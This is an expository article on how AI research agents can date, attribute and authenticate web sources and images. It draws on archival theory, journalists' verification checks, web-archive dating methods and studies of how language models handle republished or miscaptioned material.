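# Teaching AI research agents to date, attribute and authenticate their sources

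## What it means to date, attribute and authenticate a source

A research agent is a language model that searches, opens sources and writes a cited answer over many steps. Readers depend on the pages, documents and pictures behind that answer, so they need to know what those sources are. Dating a source means working out when it was made or first appeared, attributing it means working out who made it, and authenticating it means checking that it is what it is said to be. Historians, archivists and courts have done this work on paper records for centuries, and journalists now do it with posts, photographs and video. A research agent has to do the same work, usually with fewer clues.

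An invented case shows that dating, attributing and authenticating a source are separate questions. A user asks an agent whether the footbridge at Callow Mill is open. The agent answers that the council has closed it because inspectors found cracks in two piers, and it cites a page on a local news site. The page is dated 14 March 2026, has a reporter's byline, and contains the agent's statement almost word for word. But a council engineer wrote those words in 2011, in a notice on the council's website. The owner of the news site copied the notice, gave it a new date and byline, and added a newspaper photographer's picture of a cracked bridge in another country. The council repaired the footbridge in 2012, and it has been open ever since.

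A cited source supports a claim if it actually states or shows it, and the page does state that the bridge is closed. But the text first appeared in 2011, fifteen years before the date on the page. The engineer wrote the words and the foreign photographer took the picture; the named reporter did neither. The photograph is genuine and the wording is a faithful copy of a genuine notice, but the page as a whole is a fake because its owner presents it as a news report from March 2026. The agent's answer is wrong, and checking only for support would not reveal the error.

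Much of the research on agents' citations measures whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses an automatic judge to measure this for a small agent tested on a corpus of research papers. The score peaks near 0.58, which leaves about 42 percent of cited claims unsupported. The paper acknowledges that the score doesn't measure correctness, so an agent can score well while citing the wrong papers. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and on-topic sources can hide factual errors in commercial agents' output.

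In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) say a good report should be grounded in the documents the agent has gathered, consistent across those documents, and complete with respect to the question. A report based on re-dated copies could still meet all three conditions, since none of them concerns where the documents came from. Copying can even make the sources look more consistent. In an example from *LaunderBench* (2026), every page gives the same founding year for an invented town, and all of them trace back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. That post is their evidence root, the original report from which several pages take a claim.

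### Provenance and authenticity in the archive

Archivists have the most developed vocabulary for dating, attributing and authenticating sources. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft guideline from a group of US federal agencies, defines provenance as "information regarding the origins, custody, and ownership of an item or collection". InterPARES, in its entry *provenance*, treats it as the relationships between records and the people or organisations that created, kept and used them. The same entry quotes a definition for the web, from a group at the standards body W3C, in which provenance is itself a record that describes the people and processes that produced or delivered a resource.

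Under the W3C wording, provenance is a record, so someone can get it wrong or forge it, and it needs checking like any other record. The date and byline on the Callow Mill page are provenance information in this sense, and both are false.

FADGI defines authenticity as "the quality of being genuine, not a counterfeit, and free from tampering", a definition it takes from the dictionary of the Society of American Archivists. According to the dictionary's entry, archivists usually infer authenticity from evidence inside and outside the document. For instance, the ink must be as old as the date on the page, and the style must match that of other documents they already accept as authentic. The entry also quotes Lynch's 2000 remark that authentication tests a specific claim, such as whether X wrote a document, and does not answer the open question of who wrote it. Authentication is therefore a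 narrower task than attribution. An investigator could prove that the reporter did not write the Callow Mill text without learning that an engineer did.

None of this makes an authentic document true. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, explains why with a distinction from diplomatics, the study of how people create, format and hand down documents. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it. It is diplomatically authentic if its writer followed the practice of the time and place named in the text, and the right person signed it. It is historically authentic if what it reports is true. Duranti insists that the three are wholly independent, and the examples bear this out:

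| Document | Legally | Diplomatically | Historically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that an office issued correctly, with wrong facts in it | authentic | authentic | false |
| A papal brief that lacks the customary dating formula | can be authentic | inauthentic | can be authentic |
| A medieval replacement for a lost deed, with a counterfeit seal | false | false | authentic |

Fires and wars often destroyed medieval documents, and an owner with no other proof was treated as having no rights. So owners made replacement deeds with the same information as the lost ones and forged the signatures and seals. Such a deed is a forgery, but a historian would be wrong to conclude from this that the owner had no right to the land.

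The same distinction arose in a modern dispute. In September 2004 the American network CBS broadcast a report on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard, using memos attributed to Bush's late commanding officer, Jerry Killian. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, then told a newspaper that she believed the memos were forgeries, but according to Salon (2004) she also vouched for the views expressed in them. *CBS Backs Away From Authenticity of Documents*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the network similarly acknowledged the memos' questionable origin but maintained that the thrust of its story was true.

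If Knox was right on both points, the evidence for Killian's views was Knox's own memory, and the memos added nothing to it, because a forger can type anything. An inauthentic document can contain a true statement, but the name of its supposed author is no evidence that the statement is true. An agent that discovers a forgery among its sources should stop relying on it for the claim, but should not conclude that the claim is false.

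Duranti also writes that in the ancient world a document counted as authentic because a temple, public office or archive held it, and eventually people began to take forgeries to the record offices to have them accepted. A respected web address can mislead in the same way, because it shows who hosts a copy, which may have little to do with who wrote the original.

### The five checks taught to journalists

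Journalists usually start from a post or a picture of unknown origin. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide from an organisation that trained reporters, sets out five checks, each with a question:

- Provenance: is this the original item, or a copy of one?
- Source: who wrote the text, took the picture or opened the account?
- Date: when did they do so?
- Location: where did they set up the account or capture the picture?
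- Motivation: why did they do it?

"Provenance" here means only whether the checker has the original, a narrower sense than in the archive. The guide puts this check first because the other checks can mislead when applied to a copy. Someone who investigated the Callow Mill page without looking for an earlier version would learn about the site's owner but nothing about the engineer. People can easily make copies by downloading a video from one platform and uploading it to another. For pictures, the guide recommends reverse image search, which finds pages containing the same picture or similar ones.

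For the source check, the guide distinguishes the person who posted an item from the person who captured it. If an eyewitness in Cairo sends a video to a friend in Paris who then posts it, the reporter needs to find the eyewitness. A post's timestamp records the upload, which may come days or years after the capture, and a location tag can be wrong or can belong to someone else's upload. Motivation is the weakest of the five checks. First Draft concedes that it is nearly impossible to verify, and that even asking the person may not reveal the truth.

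The guide tells reporters to start with a simpler question than any of the five, whether the event happened at all. A reporter who sees a video of chaos at a Chicago airport, for example, should first look for other reports of trouble there. A research agent needs to ask that question too, and its answers need a further check that the list leaves out, whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. Reporters verify a video before they write the sentence that relies on it, but an agent's answer already links the sentence to the source.

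### What a research agent sees of a page

How far an agent can carry out these checks depends on the material it receives. A retrieval-augmented model answers from documents or images fetched at the time of the question, and the simplest kind fetches once and then writes. Research agents work in a loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) also contrasts such agents with "static" retrieval. Tracing a source's origin takes extra searches, which a model that fetches only once cannot make.

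The agent begins by writing a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results. Yu and colleagues formally describe each result as a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract. Some services add a date. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a date field called "page_age" that holds the time of the last update. Its sample result is a Wikipedia article with a page age of April 30, 2025, which does not show when the article first went online. Newer versions of the tool let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them. This saves space but could remove a note that a page is a reprint.

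Some agents rely on snippets and do not open the pages, which Yu and colleagues list as "surface-level skimming" among the errors they look for. To open a page, an agent sends the address to a fetch tool. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the title, the text and the time of retrieval. It extracts text from PDF files, cuts pages off at a length limit if the developer has set one, and does not support pages that need JavaScript to load their content. An agent that can also handle images may receive one.

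A web page's layout shows a reader whether a date belongs to the article or to an advertisement beside it, and which caption goes with which photograph. Converting the page to plain text obscures these connections, and extraction software may also remove the dates and captions themselves. *PACE* (2026) points out that an extractor is never neutral, because it determines which information survives. Some researchers' prompts treat these details as dispensable. A grading prompt in *ReScraper* (2026) gives full marks for completeness even if the extract lacks "trivial pieces (a date, a byline, a single caption)". A prompt in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) orders the removal of date stamps, author names and captions such as "Source: Getty Images". *ReScraper* and *PACE* deal with text for language-model data pipelines, so they do not establish what any particular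 agent receives. Still, a credit line might be the only text on the Callow Mill page that leads to the real photographer.

Even the full code of a page may not help much. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that HTML, the language of web pages, has no built-in layer for recording who wrote a page or what it derives from. That is slightly too strong, since HTML has an optional author field, but publishers can type any name into it. The owner of the Callow Mill site would have typed the reporter's.

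A digital camera stores the time, the camera settings and sometimes the coordinates in the image file as Exif data. First Draft warns that almost all social media platforms remove this data on upload. Even when it survives, Claude does not receive it, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and OpenAI states that its models process neither metadata nor original file names. An agent that can download the file and run code on it could read any Exif data that remains. Recent Claude models also reduce an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449, which could make a distant shop sign or number plate unreadable.

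The page's history is also missing. The fetch tool returns one version, which may be an outdated stored copy, and does not list earlier ones. For security reasons, Anthropic restricts the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the agent can open an archived copy only if a user or an earlier result has supplied its address.

After all this the agent may have two timestamps, one for the last update and one for its own visit. Both can only be later than the text's first appearance, so they help set only the later of its date bounds, the earliest and latest dates that the evidence allows. It is easy to infer more from them than that. *SourceBench* (2026), which scores the web pages that AI answers cite, uses an automatic judge to rate each page's freshness from 1 to 5. The judge checks the search result's "last updated" field first, then the result's date, and finally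 clues in the text. Under those rules, in the spring of 2026 the fake Callow Mill page would have earned a 5 and the council's honestly dated notice at most a 2.

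## Finding when a page or document first appeared

One text can have half a dozen dates attached to it, and it is easy to take one of them for another. The dates of the Callow Mill notice lie fifteen years apart:

| Date | What it records | For the Callow Mill text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the thing described happened | 2011, when inspectors found the cracks |
| Writing | When someone composed the words | 2011, when the engineer drafted the notice |
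| First publication | When the words first became public | 2011, on the council's website |
| Revision or republication | When someone changed the page or issued the text again | 14 March 2026, if the site's owner gave the true day |
| Archive capture | When a web archive saved a copy | Any day on which an archive visited either site |
| Crawl | When a search engine's program fetched the page | Some day after the copy went online |

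Web servers do not help much in finding when a page was first published. HTTP, the protocol they use to send pages, has one header for the time of the response ("Date") and another for the last change ("Last-Modified"), but it formally defines none for the time of creation, as *Memento-Datetime is not Last-Modified* (Nelson, 2010) points out. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) prints the headers of a blog post whose address contains the date 11 February 2012. The server gave 27 February 2013 as the last change and 2 March 2013 as the time of the response. An agent that read only the headers would date the post a year too late.

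Web archives label their copies with a Memento-Datetime, which normally records when the archive made the copy. According to the Memento project's guide for version histories, a page's Last-Modified date can be earlier or later than the Memento-Datetime, so one cannot be used in place of the other.

### Date bounds

Historians rarely find the exact day someone wrote an undated document, so they look for the earliest and latest possible dates, called the *terminus post quem* and the *terminus ante quem*. If a will mentions a granddaughter born in 1702, its author wrote that clause in 1702 or later. If a clerk copied the will into a register in 1710, the author wrote it in 1710 or earlier.

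Each further piece of evidence can only narrow the range. If the lower bounds are L₁, L₂ and so on, and the upper bounds are U₁, U₂ and so on, then the true date t satisfies

max(L₁, L₂, …) ≤ t ≤ min(U₁, U₂, …).

If the latest lower bound falls after the earliest upper bound, some evidence is wrong or belongs to a different text. The same comparison works for photographs, using clues from what the picture shows.

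Suppose a page displays the date 12 March 2026. One passage cites a report published on 14 April 2021, and a web archive saved a copy of the page containing that passage on 3 May 2021. The passage can't be older than the report or newer than the archived copy, so it was written between 14 April and 3 May 2021, almost five years before the date on the page.

This holds only if the archived version already contains the passage. An agent has to open the capture to check, because a list of captures shows only that the address existed in 2021, not what the page contained. If the passage is missing, someone added it after 3 May 2021, and that date becomes a lower bound for when it appeared on the page. The upper bound is the date of the first later capture that contains it, or of the agent's own visit if no capture does. The text in the 2021 capture still dates from 3 May 2021 or earlier, but the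 report no longer sets a lower bound for it, because the citation was added later.

The lower bound also depends on when the report became available. Organisations often send reports to journalists before the official release, so a writer could have quoted this one some days before 14 April. An agent that knows of an early release should move the bound earlier to match.

A British political dispute in 2020 involved this kind of evidence. On 25 May 2020 Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told the press, "Last year I wrote about the possible threat of coronaviruses". Yasseri (2020), in *Dominic Cummings*, reports that Cummings had published a blog post on pandemics on 4 March 2019. But archived copies showed that the passage mentioning a coronavirus was added later. *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, used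 captures from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, to date the addition to between 8 and 15 April 2020. Yasseri narrowed the range to 11 to 15 April. The New Statesman (2020) compared a capture of 9 April, which lacked the passage, with one of 3 May, which had it.

All three ranges are compatible, and the narrowest is 11 to 15 April. The blog's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, recorded an edit at 20:55 on 14 April, which falls within that range. The sitemap and the archive are independent records, so their agreement makes the date hard to dispute.

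The added passage was a quotation, and Full Fact reports that an unnamed source in the prime minister's office said the original post had linked to the quoted article. By that account the quoted words were older than the post, although they were not added to the blog until thirteen months after it was published. Cummings's statement to the press was about what the blog had contained in 2019, so the relevant date was that of the edit.

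### A procedure for collecting the evidence

An agent can gather bounds in roughly this order, with the quicker checks first:

1. Copy out the passage that supports the claim. The agent is looking for the date of that passage, which may differ from the date of the page around it.

2. Note every date that the page gives for itself, both in the visible text and in the code. Many news pages have hidden fields for the time of publication and the time of the last modification. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) displays 11:08 am, and its code gives 18:08 in universal time, which is the same moment if the site uses US Pacific time. The code also puts the last modification sixteen minutes before publication, perhaps because the writer finished the article and then scheduled it. Small contradictions like these are usually innocent. All such dates come from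 the publisher, and the publisher can change them.

3. Read the server's Last-Modified header. If the server is honest, the page existed by then. SalahEldeen and Nelson warn that many servers deliberately return recent dates to attract search engines' crawlers, so a recent value means little.

4. Check the sitemap, which may give the time of each page's latest edit. Publishers control sitemaps too, but someone who quietly edits a page may forget that the site's software logs the change.

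5. Work out the times of posts that link to the page or repeat its text. On X, the number that identifies a post has encoded its time of creation since late 2010. Dividing the number by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. A post numbered 1,500,000,000,000,000,000 would date from 5 March 2022. The platform assigns the number, so the user cannot choose a false one. A post that quotes the passage gives an upper bound for the passage, while a bare link gives one only for the page.

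6. Look up when someone registered the domain name. A page that displays an earlier date than its domain's registration needs an explanation, such as a move from another address. The registration is no evidence about the text's life elsewhere, and if the name once lapsed, the record may cover only the newest owner.

7. Find references in the passage to things with known dates, such as reports, laws or events. The latest of them sets a lower bound, whatever the page displays. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found a page supposedly last updated in 2020 whose text mentions that Finland joined NATO in 2023, along with facts from 2024.

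8. Search for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks and list the other copies. Each copy with a trustworthy date gives an upper bound for the words they share.

9. Ask web archives for captures of the page and of any older copies, then find the last capture without the passage and the first one with it.

10. Take the latest lower bound and the earliest upper bound. If they cross, go back and find out which piece of evidence was wrong.

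References count in step 7 only if they belong to the article itself. El Lahib and colleagues also found a 2016 article beside a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. An agent that receives both as one block of plain text could conclude that the article dates from 2023 or later.

Archive captures are usually the best evidence in the list because a third party sets their dates. For step 9, the Memento standard lets software request a page as it stood at a chosen time. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) describes this request and the "TimeMap", a list of a page's known earlier versions. An agent with a restricted fetch tool like Anthropic's needs a separate archive tool to use Memento.

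The agent can find when a passage first appeared without opening every capture. It opens the middle one, checks for the passage, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. SalahEldeen and Nelson used this method to find when links first appeared on other pages. For CNN's home page, which had more than 23,000 captures, it took fewer than fifteen steps. The method fails if someone removed the passage and later restored it, because it assumes that the text changed only once.

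### Estimating age from the earliest traces

SalahEldeen and Nelson automated part of this work in 2013. Their tool, Carbon Date, starts from the observation that a new page leaves traces elsewhere as people share it and programs visit it. The earliest trace should fall soon after publication. Given an address, the tool collects six dates:

- the first time anyone shortened the address with the link-shortening service Bitly
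- the first tweet containing the address, from the search service Topsy
- the first capture in any public web archive
- the date on which Google crawled the page
- the first appearance of a link to the page on other pages that Google lists
- the server's Last-Modified date

Carbon Date uses the earliest of these dates as its estimate. For the Memento project's home page, it found an archive capture from 30 September 2009, a tweet from 9 November 2009 and a Google crawl from 16 November 2009. The link on another page and the Bitly record were both from 2011, and the Last-Modified date was from 2012. The tool therefore returned 30 September 2009.

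A Google crawl date can help show when a news article, blog post or video first appeared. According to the paper, crawlers usually fetch such pages only once, so the last crawl is often also the first. This would not work for a home page that changes daily, because crawlers revisit it.

To test Carbon Date, SalahEldeen and Nelson assembled 1,200 addresses with known dates, 100 from each of twelve sources, including news sites, blogs, YouTube, long-established domains and pages whose dates a person had read on screen. The tool produced an estimate for 910 of them, about 76 percent. The estimate was correct to the day for 393, about a third of the 1,200. Google supplied the closest date for 370 pages, Topsy for 236, archives for 152, Bitly for 96, the Last-Modified header for 53 and links on other pages for three. Archives give the most trustworthy dates, but the tool would have done much worse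 with archives alone.

Some of the known dates are doubtful. For long-established sites, the paper relies partly on domain registration dates, although an owner can register a domain long before publishing anything on it. The paper also tries to measure how much each source contributes by removing one at a time, but the figures are confusing. It treats the area under a curve as the error, yet that area shrinks when a useful source is removed.

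Taking the earliest date is reasonable as long as no trace can come before the page, but a single false early date overrides any number of correct later ones. The method discards archive dates before 1995 and dates in the future. This removes obvious errors but would not catch a plausible false date from a server, such as 2008. An agent should therefore check how each early date arose before accepting it. It would also need to replace any of the 2013 services that no longer respond.

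Carbon Date estimates the age of a web address. It would have correctly dated the Cummings post to 2019, but that would not have shown when the disputed passage was added. SalahEldeen and Nelson describe an earlier method by Jatowt and colleagues that splits a page into parts and searches the archive for the first version containing each one. This method is the right one for dating a disputed passage, although it is subject to the archive's delays, which range from a few hours for popular pages to more than a year for others.

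### How the evidence misleads

Publishers have a reason to refresh dates because search engines often favour recent pages. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing earlier studies, that most page updates are minor edits, such as a corrected typo, which still reset the displayed date. The text under a new date may therefore be entirely old. A refreshed date can be honest, since an editor may have reread the article and found it still accurate, but readers cannot tell this from the date.

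Backdating means putting an early date on a late text, perhaps to seem to have predicted an event or met a deadline. Adding new words to an old post, as Cummings did, has the same effect without any false date on the page. An investigator can expose backdating by finding that the text refers to something that happened after the claimed date, that an early capture of the page lacks the text, or that the domain did not yet exist. If a careful forger avoids all three, this evidence may show only the latest date the text could have first appeared, not how much earlier it did.

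Ordinary changes to page content also make search engines' date filters unreliable. Researchers who test forecasting systems use these filters to restrict results to pages from before a given day, which is meant to hide the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to distrust the filters: publishers update pages without changing the reported date, sidebars and comments show current material, and the search engine may be unable to determine when a page first appeared.

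El Lahib and colleagues measured how often searches limited to pages from before a given date return later information. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched Google for pages from before the day each question opened. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. Later information appeared in 33.2 percent of the 38,879 pages from Google and 34.5 percent of the 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. For 41 percent of the questions on Google, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023.

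On Google, 46.3 percent of pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 26.6 percent when it was in 2025, because older pages had had more time to change. These percentages are approximate, since a language model made the judgments and it exactly matched human ratings of severity on only 76.1 percent of 134 documents. Even a much lower rate would make the filter unsafe for dating a passage, because it selects pages by a reported date but returns their current text.

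Web archives can't always show when a page first appeared, because they don't hold everything. SalahEldeen and Nelson, summarising their own earlier work, put the share of web pages with at least one archived copy at 16 to 79 percent, depending on how researchers drew the sample. About 11 percent of the material people shared on social media disappeared within a year, some of it possibly before any archive had copied it. Some archives also withheld their copies for six to twelve months. These figures are more than a decade old, and the gaps in archived news are now growing for another reason.

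Publishers fear that AI companies will collect training data from the Internet Archive, so many of them block its crawlers. In April 2026 Fortune (2026), citing Wired, reported that 241 sites denied access, 23 of them news organisations. A month later Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, named the US newspaper chains McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing among those restricting it. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that European media restrict it too. Fortune also explains that publishers can keep their own archives, but blocking the Internet Archive means losing a third party's copy, which shows how a story read before its publisher revised it.

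An article may also vanish when its site closes if no archive has saved it in time. Salon, whose 2004 report on the Killian memos was mentioned earlier, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was ceasing publication. The Internet Archive holds more than 250,000 of its articles, according to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), but as of late November it was unclear how long the originals would stay online.

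A missing early capture is therefore weak evidence that a page is new. Blocking can also make a copy look older than the original. If a newspaper blocks the archive but a site that copies its articles does not, the archive will hold only the copy, and an agent that ranks pages by first capture would credit the copying site.

The oldest copy that a search finds may not be the original. Yasseri's article about the Cummings blog is dated 28 May 2020 on Yasseri's own site and 12 July on the Inforrm site, but there could be a third copy from before 28 May. The order is easier to establish for Deck and Tameez's article, because a blog that reposted it on 23 May 2026 kept the original byline and time, 20 May at 5:03 pm. Copiers who want to pass as authors remove those details. If an agent found the Callow Mill text in a 2013 forum post and nowhere earlier, it could say that the text existed by 2013,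 but not that the forum user wrote it.

### How language models use the dates they see

A research agent often has only the displayed date to go on, so it matters how much weight language models give it. To test this, Fang and colleagues had seven models rank 100 passages for each query, then rank them again with an invented publication date added to each passage. The passage ranked last was dated 1 January 2025, the next one up was dated 1 January 2024, and so on back to 1926 for the passage ranked first. Only the dates had changed, so a model that judged relevance alone should have kept its order.

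All seven models moved passages with recent dates up the ranking. The average date of the top ten shifted by up to 4.78 years, and one passage moved 95 places. In a separate test on pairs of equally relevant passages, putting an old date on the preferred passage and a new date on the other reversed the model's choice in up to 25 percent of cases on average.

A complete reversal of the ranking would have moved the average date in the top ten by 90 years. Even for the most susceptible model, Llama 3 8B, the shift was only about a twentieth of that. For GPT-4o it was 1.3 or 1.4 years, depending on the set of queries. These models are also old. Still, a site owner can type any date above a passage, and the experiment shows that doing so can change which passages an agent reads first.

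*TREK*, a study from October 2026, tests newer models on the harder problem of choosing between pages that contradict each other because the facts have changed. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing test sets. In one part of the study, the models searched the live web, and GPT-5.4 answered 70.1 percent correctly, compared with 48.6 percent without search.

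The researchers then examined the errors by checking whether the search had found the necessary evidence and giving the model only the right pages. In the failures they reviewed for GPT-5.4, the model mishandled the evidence in 88.9 percent of cases and failed to find it in 27.8 percent, with some cases involving both. Better searching would not have fixed most of these answers, because the model had the right page but chose badly or misread it.

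To find out what kinds of page mislead models, Hu and colleagues built fixed collections of documents for the same questions and turned web search off. Every collection contained the right evidence, usually alongside some fifteen to twenty other pages. These were of four kinds:

- Outdated pages gave an answer that had once been true.
- Off-target pages answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world.
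- Republished pages were outdated pages with new dates and unchanged claims.
- Fabricated pages were copies of the right evidence in which a language model had replaced the answer with a false one.

One question was about a record number of award wins. An outdated page from before February 2024 listed Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins each, and the republished version repeated this under a 2026 date.

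| Pages in the collection | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With republished and fabricated pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same pages, source addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Old pages with accurate dates did little harm. Hu and colleagues note that in earlier tests of this kind, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the right one, so a model could succeed by picking the newest. Once the false pages had new dates or new contents, GPT-5.4-mini scored 27.8 points lower than with the right evidence alone, and 36.8 points lower when it could not see where the pages came from. The number of pages does not explain the loss. In a side experiment where the only misleading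 pages were outdated ones, varying their number from 5 to 20 made no significant difference, and neither did the position of the right page.

The study doesn't show how much of the damage comes from republication, because it always adds republished and fabricated pages together. It also instructs the models to find the latest value that still holds, "using the document dates to order them". A model that followed this instruction would rank a republished page above a genuine one. Some of the errors may therefore come from following the instruction rather than from credulity, and a developer who gives an agent a similar instruction should expect similar errors.

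Hu and colleagues also swapped labels between pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the correct evidence and the outdated pages swapped timestamps, and by 23.6 points when the correct evidence and the false pages swapped source domains. They conclude that models rely heavily on timestamps and sources instead of content. That seems fair for source domains but is too strong for timestamps, since a model that went by displayed dates alone would have lost far more than 7.3 points.

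The domain result also needs caution, because the republished and fabricated pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info, and the swap put those addresses on the genuine evidence. Distrusting such addresses is sensible, and real copiers choose more ordinary ones. The scores with addresses hidden may therefore be closer to what happens with a convincing fake, although hiding them also concealed the good reputation of genuine sources.

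The study tried three ways of helping the models, and only filtering made a large difference. Filtering has the model discard irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy pages before answering from the rest. When the collection included republished and fabricated pages, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 percent and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1 to 59.0 percent. When addresses were also hidden, both models reached 43.1 percent with filtering. But filtering slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score, from 64.6 to 62.5 percent, when the collection held only outdated pages, and it lowered both models' scores when the collection held both outdated and off-target pages. Discarding pages risks losing the right one, so filtering helps only when enough of the others are false.

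The paper reports two conflicting sets of filtered scores for GLM-4.7-Flash. The main results give 19.8 percent with addresses visible and 18.9 percent with them hidden, far below the unfiltered scores. The appendix gives 41.4 and 36.4 percent, well above the unfiltered scores. Until one set is corrected, the study cannot show whether filtering helps or harms that model.

The gains for the other two suggest that the models could recognise many of the false pages but did not do so until instructed. The filtering instruction mentions untrustworthy information, whereas the ordinary instruction covers only dates and relevance. Telling an agent to judge each page's reliability before it answers takes little effort, and this evidence suggests it is worth doing where republished or invented pages are likely.

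Hu and colleagues state several limits. The 144 questions are all in English, and the budget did not allow more. The facts change over days or weeks, not minutes. Programs and language models made the false pages, which may not reflect the full variety of real misinformation. Two people checked 30 questions and could still identify the right answer in each, but Hu and colleagues cannot rule out that some other questions became unanswerable. They did not try training the models. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the controlled test because it would have cost nearly $900 per model, so the table covers only smaller models.

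The models in the controlled test could also only compare the pages they were given. They could not search for an older copy of a sentence or open an archived version. Either step might have exposed a republished page immediately, because each republished page was a real page with a real earlier date.

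## Recognising a genuine picture with a false caption

The photograph of the cracked bridge on the Callow Mill page is a miscaptioned image, a genuine picture that someone presents with a false date, place, event or author. Researchers also call such pictures out-of-context images. Real cases can be just as crude. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) describes how, in April 2020, people passed off pictures of body bags in Ecuador as pictures of Covid-19 victims in New York hospitals. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) reports that an official of Nepal's Madhesh Province used photographs of Delhi as evidence of building work in the province.

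*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a survey in which miscaptioned images made up more than 40 percent of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers dealt with in 2023. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) attributes their appeal to people's tendency to believe anything that looks like a direct record of the world.

Forensic tests for editing or AI generation don't catch genuine pictures with false captions. They look for traces such as a pasted area whose noise differs from its surroundings, or patterns left by an image generator, and an unaltered photograph has neither. A perfect detector would label the photograph authentic, and a reader could easily take that to mean the caption is true. *UNMATCH* (2026) describes the problem as one of correspondence between the picture and the claim. To check that correspondence, an investigator needs information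 from outside the picture about who took it, where and when, and what it shows.

### Searching for older copies

Fact-checkers get most of that information from reverse image search. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, looked through fact-checking articles about pictures and found that 86 percent mention it, while about 2 percent mention working out the location from visible clues. An investigator usually proceeds like this:

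1. Save several still frames if the item is a video, because the search engines compare pictures. Each change of scene needs its own frame, since an editor may have joined clips from different events.

2. Run every picture through several search engines. Their indexes differ, and one may hold a copy that the others lack. Cropping away borders and added text can help.

3. Sort the matching pages by date.

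4. Open the oldest matches and check that each shows the same picture as part of the article itself, using archived captures where the displayed date is in doubt.

5. Follow any credit line to the photographer or news agency and find the original caption.

6. Compare the original caption with the one under test, item by item: event, place, date and people.

Tonglet and colleagues describe a photograph that people shared with a caption saying it showed an Indian plane evacuating Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers established that the photographer took it in 2013 aboard a US plane in the Philippines.

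An older copy of a photograph, like an older copy of a text, sets the latest possible date for the original, so any caption that gives a later date is false. A single reliable copy from 2020 would have refuted the Kabul caption, even if nobody had identified the Philippines as the location. It would not have established what the picture shows, because the older page may have miscaptioned it too, which is why the original caption matters. An older copy also can't refute a caption that gives the right date but the wrong town.

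A search that finds no older copy is much weaker evidence than one that does. Tonglet and colleagues tested Google's reverse image search on pictures that fact-checkers had already traced to earlier copies, and it found usable pages for only 66.2 percent of them. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) had no usable pages for 172 of 624 fact-checked pictures, and tried to date such pictures from news articles instead.

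A search that finds no older copy of a picture is weak evidence that the picture is new. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 pictures that all claim to be new, and half are really old. At a success rate of 66.2 percent, the search finds older copies of 331 of the 500 old pictures and misses 169. That leaves 669 pictures with no older copy found, of which 169, or about 25 percent, are old. If 900 of the 1,000 were old, which is plausible for pictures that already look suspicious, the share would be about 75 percent. The true figures are probably worse for a single engine, since some old pictures were never online before. Even a new picture can have a caption that gives the wrong place or names.

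These tests excluded articles by other fact-checkers and any pages published after the fact-check, so that the search results would not give away the answer. An agent in ordinary use has no such restriction and may find that somebody has already investigated the picture.

### Automating the procedure: 5Pils and COVE

Early programs for this task only scored how well a picture and its caption matched. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych wanted a program that would recover a picture's true story. They built the 5Pils dataset from 1,676 pictures that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated. GPT-4 extracted the answers to First Draft's five questions from the fact-checkers' articles, and three students checked a sample of 50.

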